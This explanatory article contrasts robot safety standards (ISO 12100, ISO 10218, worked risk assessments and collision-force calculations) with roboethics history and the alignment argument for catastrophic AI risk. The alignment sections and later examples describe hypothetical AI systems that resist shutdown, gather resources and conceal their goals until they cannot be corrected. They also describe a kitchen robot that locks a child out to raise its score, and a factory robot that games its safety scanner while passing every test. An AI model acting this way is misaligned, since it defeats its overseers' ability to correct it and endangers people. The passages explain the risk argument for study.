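# Robot safety engineers, roboethicists and the idea of catastrophic AI risk

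## Three groups and what each means by a safe robot

People in robot safety engineering, roboethics and AI alignment all try to protect people from intelligent machines. Safety engineers write the technical standards that robot manufacturers follow. Roboethicists study the duties of people who design, make and use robots, and how robots affect society. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what people want, and many fear that a system far more capable than people could otherwise do harm on a global scale. Members of the three fields have often discussed the same machine but meant different things by calling it safe.

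Robots and AI overlap only partly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes a robot as a physical machine that moves and exerts force on the world, and AI as any artificial computational system that shows intelligent behaviour. A program that writes text is therefore AI but not a robot, while a typical factory arm is a robot without AI because it repeats a fixed script with hardly any sensing and no learning.

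The three groups would ask different questions about a wheeled, one-armed robot that puts away plates, toys and knives in a kitchen while a small child plays on the floor. A safety engineer would ask how hard the arm can hit the child. A roboethicist would ask who is responsible if the child is hurt, and how depending on the robot would affect the household. An alignment researcher would ask what a far more capable version of the robot would do to achieve a badly stated goal.

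### Machine safety standards

Safety engineers are the oldest of these groups and have no founding event. They work for manufacturers, regulators and accident-prevention bodies, and they meet in the technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A draft becomes an international standard when at least 75 per cent of the members who vote approve it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers call ISO 12100, is the basic text for machines of every kind. More specific standards, such as ISO 10218 for factory robots, build on its vocabulary and method and take precedence where they differ from it.

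ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a risk assessment, the engineer first sets the limits of the machine, such as what it is for and how far it reaches. The engineer next lists the hazards and estimates how severe and how likely each harm would be. The engineer then judges whether the design has reduced the risk enough and, if it has not, changes the design and repeats the steps.

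For the kitchen robot, the list would include the swinging arm, the knife in the gripper and the joint that could trap a small finger. It would also have to include what ISO calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a child hanging on the arm. The designer first tries to remove or reduce each hazard through the design itself, for instance by making the arm light, slow and padded. Guards and protective devices address the remaining risks. For example, a sensor might stop the arm when a child comes close. Warnings in the manual cover any risks that are left after that.

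Unlike padding, which protects the child whatever the electronics do, the sensor has to work at the right moment. Engineers call this part of the problem functional safety. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *functional safety* (2013) as the part of overall safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs.

ISO 12100 deliberately excludes damage to domestic animals, property and the environment. A robot that runs over a cat or breaks plates has therefore caused no harm in the standard's sense, unless it also injures a person. Electropedia's *harm* (2013) defines the term more widely, to include damage to property and the environment. The difference matters because alignment researchers would later use the kind of damage that ISO 12100 leaves out as a stock example of a machine gone wrong.

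The method also works best on a machine whose behaviour the designer can list in advance, so it is harder to apply to a robot that keeps learning in the kitchen. ISO's technical committee has noticed this problem, and its draft of the next edition, *Safety of machinery* (2025), now mentions the evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence in the clause on identifying hazards.

### Roboethics and machine ethics

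The roboethics movement began at a symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004. Its founder, the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, had coined the word two years earlier. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) describes a meeting of robotics scientists with philosophers, jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and moralists. The movement publishes workshop papers, statements of principle and research plans, such as Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), which came out of a European network of robotics laboratories.

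*Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) limits the subject to "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", rather than an artificial ethics for the robot. The harms Veruggio had listed a year earlier are correspondingly broad, from lost jobs and robots in war to patents that make useful machines too expensive for many people.

Suppose the robot arm in the kitchen stayed within every force limit and still knocked out the child's tooth. Responsibility could fall on the parents who switched the robot on and left the room, the company that sold it as suitable for families, or the programmer who wrote the software that chose the arm's path. Veruggio classed responsibility for what robots do, and for what they fail to do, as a question of "Law". The robot could also cause harm by failing to act, for example if it detected the child reaching for a knife and kept stacking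 plates. Veruggio also asked what would happen once robots were servants and "house stewards" and people's lives depended on them. Veruggio suspected that addiction to robots could be more disruptive than addiction to television or video games.

Researchers in the neighbouring field of machine ethics try to build ethical rules or moral reasoning into the machine itself. For the kitchen robot, they might write a rule that makes it put down any blade when a child is within reach, or give it a way to weigh a parent's order to hurry against the danger. Veruggio and Operto knew of this work but left it out of the first version of the roadmap. They argued that an artificial ethics in robots' control systems would lack the premises it needs until roboethics was established in society.

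Some roboticists use the word roboethics for all of this. IRI's *Roboethics*, an overview from a robotics institute in Barcelona, covers the ethics of people, machine ethics and a more speculative category it calls "Robot's Ethics". This category includes both robot rights and the protection of human interests if general AI emerges, and IRI says the technology involved is still far from reality. IRI's chronology of roboethics lists ISO's standards for industrial robots (2011) and personal care robots (2014) as landmarks. Roboethicists of this kind seem to have regarded safety engineers as colleagues, and people worried about superintelligence as only loosely connected to their field.

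### The argument for catastrophic AI risk

A superintelligence is a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, not only what they managed to specify. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a global scale, and existential risk is its extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts himself mainly among the researchers who work on this danger. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he traces their theory to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The early debate took place in essays and books. Technical papers followed, and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began working on the problem.

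The argument for catastrophic AI risk starts from the premise that people will probably be able to build AI systems much more capable than themselves. Such a system will pursue the goal its designers stated or its training gave it. That goal is likely to omit things people value, because nobody can write all of them down. A system that optimises hard for the goal will sacrifice those things whenever doing so helps. Staying in operation and controlling more resources help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. People who try to stop it may fail if it is more capable than they are.

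A learning robot's goal is often stated as a reward function, a numerical score that training pushes the system to maximise. Say the kitchen robot earns a point each minute for every object in its proper place. The child keeps taking things out, which lowers the score. A weak robot follows the child around and picks up the toys. A far more capable one might find that the score rises if the child cannot get into the kitchen, and that it stops rising if a parent switches the robot off. The robot could lock the kitchen door without hitting anyone or exceeding its arm's force limits. Designers could add a penalty for locking doors, but that would fix only one of an unknown number of omissions in the reward function.

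Häggström rests the argument on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so making a kitchen robot more intelligent would not by itself make it care more about the child. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals serve nearly every final goal. The usual examples are self-preservation and acquiring resources. Häggström adds concealment, because a system that expects people to correct it can better achieve its goal by behaving well until they can no longer do so.

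In Häggström's summary, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since nothing guarantees that the machine shares the value behind the judgement. The reply seems sound, but it establishes only that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Whether training actually produces systems that pursue one goal without limit is an empirical question. Häggström grants that the theory is not as well established as a mathematical theorem, but argues that it has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish.

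Häggström contrasts a well-known 2020 estimate, which put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, with forecasts from 2024, which often put it less than ten years away. For that reason, Häggström wants people to stop calling these concerns "long-term".

The argument also applies to AI systems without robot bodies. Häggström regards it as naïve to think that AI is harmless while robotics lags behind, because a system that is good at deception and persuasion can get people to act for it. A safety engineer sees the kitchen robot as a product that somebody will have to certify, whereas an alignment researcher uses it as an illustration and could replace the arm with an email account without changing the reasoning.

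### Predictions of robot takeover before 2004

Roboticists had encountered forecasts of takeover well before most of this literature existed, and some of the boldest came from their own laboratories. Hans Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that after 2050 robots "could replace human beings in every essential task", and that people would keep the earth as a sort of nature preserve while machines spread through the universe. Eight years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to match human intellectual abilities by 2040 and surpass them well before 2050.

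The 1999 article also describes a household robot with something close to a reward function. Its software would generate a positive signal when the robot did jobs fast or kept its batteries charged, and a negative one when it hit or broke something. Moravec expected such robots to improve "slowly but surely" and did not ask what these signals left out. An alignment researcher would start with that question, and would add that a capable enough robot would keep its batteries charged even if it were not rewarded for doing so.

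Moravec welcomed the prospect of robots succeeding humans. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Moravec denied that this would be humanity's demise and compared the robots to a new generation of children. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, saw it as a calamity. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) argued that people dominate the earth through intelligence and would lose their place to more intelligent machines. Warwick told readers to prepare for slavery and "human farms". Warwick answered the objection that people could switch the machines off by saying that people would depend on them too heavily, as they already did on the Internet. The Independent reported a milder version of the forecast, in which machines could begin taking over by the end of the twenty-first century. Some fellow scientists dismissed these forecasts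 and, according to Times Higher Education, called Warwick a "buffoon" when the Royal Institution chose the professor to give its Christmas Lectures.

Another famous warning came from outside robotics, from Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) quoted a book by Moravec on how competition from robot industries could leave people "squeezed out of existence". He also quoted Moravec's qualification that governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long while. Joy himself mainly feared self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, and small groups or single people could set them going.

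Moravec described economic competition, Warwick described rule by the more intelligent, and Joy described uncontrolled replication. None of them paid much attention to the risk that a designer would misstate a goal. A roboticist who had heard all three would not yet have heard the alignment argument, though its conclusion was much the same as theirs.

By then, according to Rodney Brooks, who built humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, journalists always asked whether clever robots would take over. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) replied that this would never happen, because people would merge with machines through implants and stay a step ahead of pure robots. He thought schools might fairly soon have to stop pupils from using neural Internet implants in exams. Pupils still sit exams without such implants, so the merger is behind the schedule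 he suggested. His reply also accepted the journalists' framing of the question as a contest between two species.

Roboethicists began from the same texts. Veruggio placed Joy among those who "sounded apocalyptic alarm", along with Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate who had warned against robots that replicate themselves. Veruggio called such questions plausible and justified, if sometimes very dramatic in tone. But the paper's proposed fields of study did not include loss of human control over machines as a separate topic. A few years later, a roboethics reading list at Georgia Tech still included Joy's essay and a book by Moravec alongside Veruggio's paper. People who came to the subject through these texts had some reason to see a later warning about superintelligence as another forecast of robot rebellion.

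Veruggio and Operto also limited the roadmap to about ten years and judged it premature to discuss robots with consciousness or free will. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who classified the attitudes expressed at Sanremo, found roboticists with long-term concerns, though their main example was the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

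## Factory robots: fences, force limits and ISO 10218

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker, died in January 1979 inside an automated storage system at the company's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The system was five storeys high, and carts weighing a ton each moved through it on rubber wheels, storing and retrieving castings with mechanical arms. According to trial testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the system had been giving apparently wrong figures for the number of parts in stock, so somebody asked Williams to climb up and get parts by hand. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he was on the third level, looking into a malfunction, when a cart struck him from behind and crushed him. The machine kept running, and half an hour passed before anyone found his body. Layne (2023),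 in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, calls a 1979 death at a car plant, evidently this one, the first robot-related death in the country.

Williams's widow sued Litton, which had designed and built the system, for negligent design and failure to warn. In August 1983 a jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of an implied warranty, and awarded the family $10 million. A Litton spokesman said the equipment was not at fault. The company later settled for less, without admitting that it had been negligent or that the verdict was proper.

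Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout, which keeps the machine from moving, was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Michigan's workers' compensation law protects employers from such claims unless they have expressly agreed to pay. No court therefore decided whether Ford had trained Williams properly or had let him go in with the lockout off, and the jury's verdict against the manufacturer is the only finding of fault.

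The family's lawyer told reporters that the question was "Who serves who?" and warned against returning to a time when factories treated people as expendable. Roboethicists would later ask much the same question. A safety engineer would start with the narrower point that Williams was standing in the path of a machine that could still move.

### Deaths and injuries since 1979

The best available count of later deaths in the United States is Layne's, made at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The government's census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions of accidents for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot had been involved. Layne found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, about 1.6 a year.

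Layne thinks this is probably an undercount, because some descriptions were short and others may have used words the search didn't include, such as "manipulator". NIOSH researchers had earlier identified more deaths over a shorter period, at least 61 between 1992 and 2015, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. The two searches may have defined "robot" differently. Layne's count is easier to check because the paper lists its search terms.

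Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths. In 32 cases the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died while someone was maintaining the robot, and where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Williams had also gone in because the machine was not working properly. Deaths stayed roughly level over the 26 years, although yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. That may mean robots became safer to work near, but there are no figures for how many hours Americans spent near them, so nobody can calculate a death rate.

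Injuries are far more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 robot accidents from severe injury reports made to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* classes about three quarters of claims as involving robot arms in workspaces shared with people. That share is surprisingly high for a period that began long before ISO issued detailed rules for such work, so the study's category is probably wider than the standard's.

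Experience does not seem to protect workers much. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a die-casting operator who died in July 1984 after a hydraulic robot pinned him against a "safety pole". He had 15 years' experience, and many at the plant thought him one of the best at working with its two robots. Layne describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the operator had entered the robot's enclosure without shutting off the power.

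### From the fence to ISO 10218

Carmakers were the first large users of industrial robots. In 1961 General Motors put the Unimate to work in a die-casting factory. The Unimate's designers meant it to handle parts of up to 500 pounds at high speed, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute. Robots of this kind repeated stored movements without detecting whether anyone was in the way, so factories put them in cages.

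A fence that is strong enough and far enough from the arm protects people whatever the robot's program does. Its weak point is the gate, because somebody has to go in to clear a jam or teach the robot a new movement. Engineers fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. For longer jobs, workers should also turn off the power and padlock the power switch off, so that nobody can start the robot while they are inside. Layne considers guarding combined with full shutdown and lockout the most effective way to prevent deaths from traditional robots.

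ISO wrote these practices into ISO 10218. The current series began in 2006 with a standard for the robot itself. In 2011 ISO revised that standard and added a second part for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with a gripper, conveyors and other machines. The division matters because a robot arm on its own has no task yet, so much of the danger depends on what the integrator attaches to it and where it is installed. ISO classes the arm alone as partly completed machinery.

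By then some factories wanted people and robots to work side by side without a fence. The 2011 edition named four ways to do this but gave few details. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that might touch people. It then spent nearly eight years revising the main standard, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and published both parts in February 2025.

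### A risk assessment for one robot cell

Suppose an integrator is designing a cell, meaning a robot application together with its safeguards. In this cell, a large arm takes 15 kg castings from a conveyor, loads them into a drilling machine and stacks the finished parts on a pallet.

The integrator begins by describing the intended use: which castings the robot will handle, how fast, how far the arm reaches and who will work nearby. ISO expects this description to cover much more than normal production. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) found that the list of tasks to consider grew from 10 in the 2011 edition to 22 in the 2025 edition, and now runs from commissioning and software integration to disposal. Because many people have died during maintenance, the longer list may prevent more deaths than the newer rules on working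 alongside a moving robot.

Foreseeable misuse comes next. A worker under pressure to keep up production might reach through the conveyor opening to free a stuck casting, or wedge the gate switch so the robot keeps running while they clean a sensor.

The integrator then lists the hazards and rates each one. ISO 12100 divides the likelihood of harm into how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could avoid the harm once it begins. It does not prescribe one scoring system. For this cell, the ratings might look like this:

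| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood without protection | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a worker who is clearing a jam | Death | High, if castings jam every week | Better conveyor, interlocked gate, lockout |
| Arm traps a worker against the drilling machine | Death | Moderate | Wider gap, limit on the arm's reach, interlocked gate |
| Gripper drops a casting when air pressure fails | Broken foot | Low | Gripper that a spring holds closed |
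| Arm sinks when the power fails | Crushed hand | Low | Brakes that engage without power |
| Worker cuts a hand on a rough casting | Minor cut | High | Smoother castings, gloves |

The integrator chooses measures in the ISO 12100 order, starting with design. If a different conveyor stops castings from jamming, workers have less reason to enter the cell, without anyone having to remember a rule. A spring-closed gripper holds the casting when the compressed air fails, even if no sensor detects the failure.

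For the hazards that remain, the integrator would probably choose a fence with an interlocked gate, plus a tunnel around the conveyor that is too narrow for a person to crawl through. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, since a second worker might still be inside. Someone has to press a reset button from a place where they can see the whole cell. Warning signs, training and the lockout procedure in the handbook come last, because they work only if people follow them.

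Each safety measure can also create a hazard. If a fence is too close to the arm, the arm can crush a person against it, as happened with the "safety pole" in 1984. The integrator therefore repeats the risk assessment after changing the design.

A person's life now depends on the gate switch, so the integrator must show that it is reliable enough. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. The grade reflects how often, on average, the function would fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. PL d, the level ISO requires for most industrial robots' safety functions, corresponds to less than one such failure in a million hours of operation, or roughly 114 years of running day and night. Designers often reach it with two separate circuits that check each other, so that one broken wire does not disable the protection.

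Finally, the integrator validates the finished cell. Even if the design includes a gate that stops the robot, someone has to open the real gate while the arm moves at full speed with its heaviest load, measure how long the arm takes to stop, and check that a person could not reach it sooner. If the arm takes longer to stop than the designer assumed, the integrator has to move the fence farther away or slow the robot down. The integrator then gives the test results, a list of the remaining risks and the instructions to the company that will run the cell.

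### What the 2025 edition changed

*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) presents the revision mainly as a clarification. Roberta Nelson Shea chaired the working group and is responsible for product safety at the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. The new text spells out requirements that careful readers could only infer from the old one. For example, the 2011 edition set no safety factor for lifting, while the new edition sets factors of 1.25 for static tests and 1.1 for dynamic ones. Nelson Shea knows of no case in which the omission caused a problem, since a robot that could not carry its load would not work.

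Most of the group's 160 members also come from industry, which may help explain why Hartmann and colleagues expect the new text to cause less disruption than its length suggests. Leading manufacturers had already adopted many of the requirements from drafts. Hartmann and colleagues still expect engineering costs to rise, even for simple cells.

The new text covers safety functions in much more detail. A safety function is a job that part of the control system must do reliably to protect people, such as stopping the robot when the gate opens. Nelson Shea counts a few required functions in the 2011 edition of the robot standard and more than 20 in the new one. They include monitoring the robot's speed, limiting the time and distance it needs to stop, and checking that it stays still while the motors remain powered. Nelson Shea says every manufacturer has gaps to fill before ISO withdraws the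 old edition, probably in spring 2027.

The revision also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N of force (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag), and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. All other robots are Class II. Safety functions on Class II robots generally need PL d, while PL b is enough for Class I because such a weak robot can do only limited harm if a safety function fails. The 2011 edition required PL d for all robots, so the change makes small robots cheaper to certify.

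Cybersecurity is new to the standard. Manufacturers and integrators must now assess whether an attacker could make the robot dangerous and, if so, protect it with measures such as passwords and encrypted connections. An intruder who could change the speed limit or switch off a safety function would invalidate the risk assessment, even if the fence were intact. The standard also requires checksums, which are short codes calculated from the safety settings. If somebody changes a limit, the code no longer matches.

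The fifth change is that ISO moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the standard's second part and dropped the term "collaborative robot". The standard now refers only to collaborative applications. A light, padded arm may be safe beside a worker when it hands over foam blocks but dangerous when it holds a knife. A company that buys a "cobot" therefore gets a machine suitable for some shared tasks, but still has to assess its own application. Nelson Shea also points out that a robot cell doesn't need a fence if scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people.

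None of this applies to the kitchen robot from the previous section; robots for homes fall under other standards. The scope of the second part excludes household products, service robots that the public can access, and medical and military uses (ISO, 2025). It also excludes hazards that arise when "the public or non-working adults" have access. A factory can train its workers and keep visitors away, but a home contains children, guests and pets.

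### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO/TS 15066 described four methods of collaborative operation. *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations* (Švarný and Hoffmann, 2018) describes two of them as much easier than the others because the robot never moves on its own while a person is close. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts when someone enters the shared space and continues after they leave. In hand guiding, a worker moves the arm directly with a control device, for example to position a heavy door.

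Speed and separation monitoring lets a person and a robot move at the same time. Sensors track the distance between them, and the robot slows down or stops before the person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, as long as the contact stays below limits for each part of the body. An integrator can calculate what either method requires.

#### How far away must a person be?

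For separation monitoring, the integrator asks how much the gap could shrink between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the robot stands still. The minimum distance S is

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d + m

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop, d is how far it travels while braking, and m is a safety margin. The margin allows for errors in the measured positions and for an arm that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

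In one example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 s to stop, travelling 0.15 m as it brakes. The margins add up to 0.2 m.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake.
- Braking adds 0.15 m and the margins add 0.20 m.

The total is 1.09 m, so the robot must begin to stop when the person is more than a metre away. More than half of that distance comes from the person's own movement. Slowing the robot can therefore reduce only the smaller part of the distance, unless it also shortens the stopping time. If stopping took 0.6 s instead of 0.3 s, the person would cover another 0.48 m, and the required distance would grow to about 1.57 m even if the robot travelled no farther while braking.

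The formula deliberately assumes the worst, that a person walks straight at the robot and never notices it, but it still depends on the sensors. When Švarný and Hoffmann wrote, light curtains and approved scanners could monitor only coarse zones. Cameras could follow a person's arms and legs, but they had not yet been shown to be reliable enough to protect people and did not have safety approval.

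#### How fast may a robot hit someone?

In power and force limiting, the question is how fast the robot can move if it might hit a worker. The usual calculation treats the body part as a mass behind a spring. When the robot hits the chest, the tissue compresses until it has absorbed the energy of the collision:

½ × μ × v² = F² / (2k)

Here v is the speed at which the two come together, F is the greatest force on the body, and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The reduced mass μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_R, with the mass of the body part, m_H:

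μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Solving for speed gives v = F / √(μk).

For example, if the limit for a brief impact on the chest is 280 N, the stiffness is 25 N/mm, the body part has a mass of 40 kg and the robot has an effective moving mass of 10 kg, then the reduced mass is 400 / 50 = 8 kg. In standard units the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, so √(8 × 25,000) is about 447. Dividing 280 by 447 gives a maximum speed of about 0.63 m/s, which is less than half the walking speed in the separation example.

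At 1 m/s the same robot would hit the chest with about 447 N, well over the limit. An integrator who wants it to move that fast has to keep it away from people, so Hartmann and colleagues think separation monitoring or an ordinary fence will often remain the better choice for fast work. For a heavier robot with 40 kg of moving mass, the speed limit falls to about 0.40 m/s.

The calculation also assumes that the chest can move away after the blow, which ISO calls transient contact. If the robot presses the worker against a wall, the motor can keep pushing after the impact, and the energy formula no longer applies. ISO calls this quasi-static contact and sets separate limits for it.

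The robot's shape matters too, because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A force of 280 N produces a pressure of 28 N per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but ten times that when it acts through a corner with an area of one square centimetre. Integrators therefore round edges, add padding and check pressure as well as force.

The force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 came from pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. In the new edition of ISO 10218, ISO moved them into an annex that is not formally binding, although the main text refers integrators to it. The separation formula is in a binding annex. The new edition also requires integrators to measure force and pressure on the finished application, so they cannot rely on a calculated speed of 0.63 m/s alone.

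### What the method assumes about the machine

This kind of risk assessment depends on knowing what the robot will do. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on AI-controlled robots, attributes the past safety of robots in living spaces to weak and slow motors, movements that engineers programmed explicitly, and simple, routine tasks. A robot that interprets open-ended instructions still benefits from weak motors but loses the other two protections.

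The method also assumes that the robot will not try to get around its own safeguards. Safety engineers plan for people who might, such as a worker who wedges a gate switch or a hacker who changes a speed limit, but they treat the robot itself only as something that can fail. This assumption is plainly correct for a robot that repeats a stored program.

It might no longer hold for a learning robot that maximises a score, like the kitchen robot that might lock a child out. Suppose the casting robot earned points for every part it stacked and lost time whenever a scanner stopped it for a passing worker. Training might lead it to stack full pallets across the workers' path. The scanner would then stop it less often, but the safety functions would still pass every test.

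Švarný and Hoffmann begin their paper by saying that safety and robotics together often evoke "images of a machine uprising in the minds of laymen", whereas roboticists struggle with much more mundane encounters. The accident figures for factories support them. None of the deaths that Layne describes individually needs to be explained by a machine's goals. Usually, a person was close to a robot that still had power.

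The engineers' methods can work without any theory of a machine's goals. A power switch locked in the off position keeps the arm from moving, whether the next command would have come from a programming error, a hacker or a badly chosen reward. A speed limit enforced by a separate, reliable circuit holds whatever the main program commands. These protections cover only physical harm within the robot's reach, and they last only while the machine cannot alter them. Within those limits, an engineer can measure how well they work before anyone walks into the cell.

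## The roboethics movement from Sanremo to the British principles

The roboethics movement held its first meeting in Sanremo in January 2004. Workers had been dying in accidents with factory robots for 25 years, but the organisers were concerned with the dangers of robots they expected to enter homes, hospitals and armies. They wanted to discuss the ethics of this before a scandal forced them to. Veruggio drew this lesson from nuclear physics and genetic engineering, where researchers had faced the consequences of their work only after "dramatic and troubling events". In many countries, a shocked public had then demanded a halt or strict controls.

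### The Sanremo symposium

Veruggio's association in Genoa, Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), organised the symposium with Paolo Dario's laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. The institute's director, the theologian José Maria Galvan, had spoken about the ethics of technology at a 2001 Tokyo workshop on humanoid robots.

Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), the organisers' final report, describes an event for politicians and the press as well as researchers. The organisers announced it at the Italian Senate, the president of the republic sent a telegram, and national television crews came to the venue, Villa Nobel. Well-known roboticists also attended, including Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Hirochika Inoue, who led a Japanese delegation and whom the organisers called one of the fathers of Japan's humanoid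 robots. The second day included talks on robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and elderly people.

The closing round table led two engineering organisations to take up roboethics. Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional body, proposed that the society form a committee on the subject. Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), proposed a workshop. The IEEE society set up its committee the same year, with Dario, Arkin and Tanie as members, and EURON agreed in 2005 to fund the workshop.

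According to the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, some of the roboticists at Sanremo had no interest in ethics and regarded their work as strictly technical. Others asked short-term questions, such as how robots could help elderly people or respect social conventions. Those with long-term concerns asked whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones. Cerqui's "long-term" category therefore referred to slow changes in society, and a person could hold such concerns without expecting robots to become much more capable.

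The blog post *Roboethics (What, Virginia, No Singularity?)* (May 2004) noted that the word "Singularity" did not appear in the symposium's abstracts. The term usually refers to a sudden break in history, for example after the creation of superhuman intelligence. The blogger disliked such talk and hoped scholars could discuss machine intelligence without it. As the blogger admitted, the abstracts are weak evidence of what people discussed over the two days. They do, however, fit Cerqui's account.

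### The EURON roadmap of 2006

The workshop, called the EURON Roboethics Atelier, took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. More than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed to the roadmap that followed in July. They declined to write a declaration of principles because nobody had given them the authority, and they called the roadmap a preliminary list of problems.

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap covers eight kinds of robot, from humanoids to surgical devices and toys, with benefits, problems and recommendations for each. The problems it lists for household robots include addiction, loss of privacy, unpredictable behaviour after learning, and unclear liability. Factory robots get less than a page, and the only problems listed are lost jobs and "technical dependability". Veruggio wrote that robotics had not yet "had to deal with dramatic situations", although a robot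 had killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in 1979. The contributors seem to have regarded factory accidents as a matter for safety engineers.

EURON's technical roadmap covered the next 20 years, but the ethics roadmap covered only ten because its contributors thought they could infer developments over that period from existing robots. They considered it premature to discuss consciousness and free will, so they left out the debate about whether robots deserve the same respect as human workers. They gave the same reasons for leaving out any ethics that robots might have of their own.

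These reasons make sense for robot rights, which may well depend on consciousness, but they are less relevant to the argument for catastrophic risk. A kitchen robot could lock the child out without feeling anything, if it had a score to raise and was competent enough to do so. The contributors gave no separate reason for leaving out loss of human control, though the ten-year limit would probably have excluded it anyway.

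Several passages come close to the subject. The chapter on humanoids begins with one of the field's most ambitious aims, a robot that could "reach - and even surpass - human intelligence". It then turns to housework and care for the elderly, without discussing what would happen if roboticists succeeded. The introduction mentions that the public was already asking whether robots could be dangerous for humankind. Veruggio used the question to show why roboethics was urgent, but the roadmap contains no answer to it. In the military chapter, the contributors recommend that roboticists watch for "potential threats to humankind", but do not say what these might be.

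The discussion of learning comes closest. Veruggio explained that robots that learn from experience can behave in ways their designers cannot predict. The same problem appears in the chapters on household robots, robot teams and military robots. The roadmap also lists the reliability of a robot's "internal evaluation systems", its ability to judge its own actions. An alignment researcher would agree that such a system might fail, but would worry at least as much about one that works as designed but leaves out something people value.

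The contributors could have read that argument, because their reading list includes a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the earth into paperclip factories. The paper is listed in the section on science and ethics, alongside papers on bioethics and information ethics.

Four years later, in the interview *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto (2010) defended the ten-year limit and criticised speculation more harshly. Veruggio called it a legend that robots would rebel or evolve into "super-humans", and complained that roboticists spread such stories out of narcissism. He criticised what he called the Pinocchio principle, the idea that a robot which copies human functions ever more perfectly will eventually become human. He argued that intelligence develops in a body and through relationships, so even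 a robot with humanlike abilities would belong to a different species. To keep the difference in mind, he suggested writing that humans have intelligence and robots have intelligence*.

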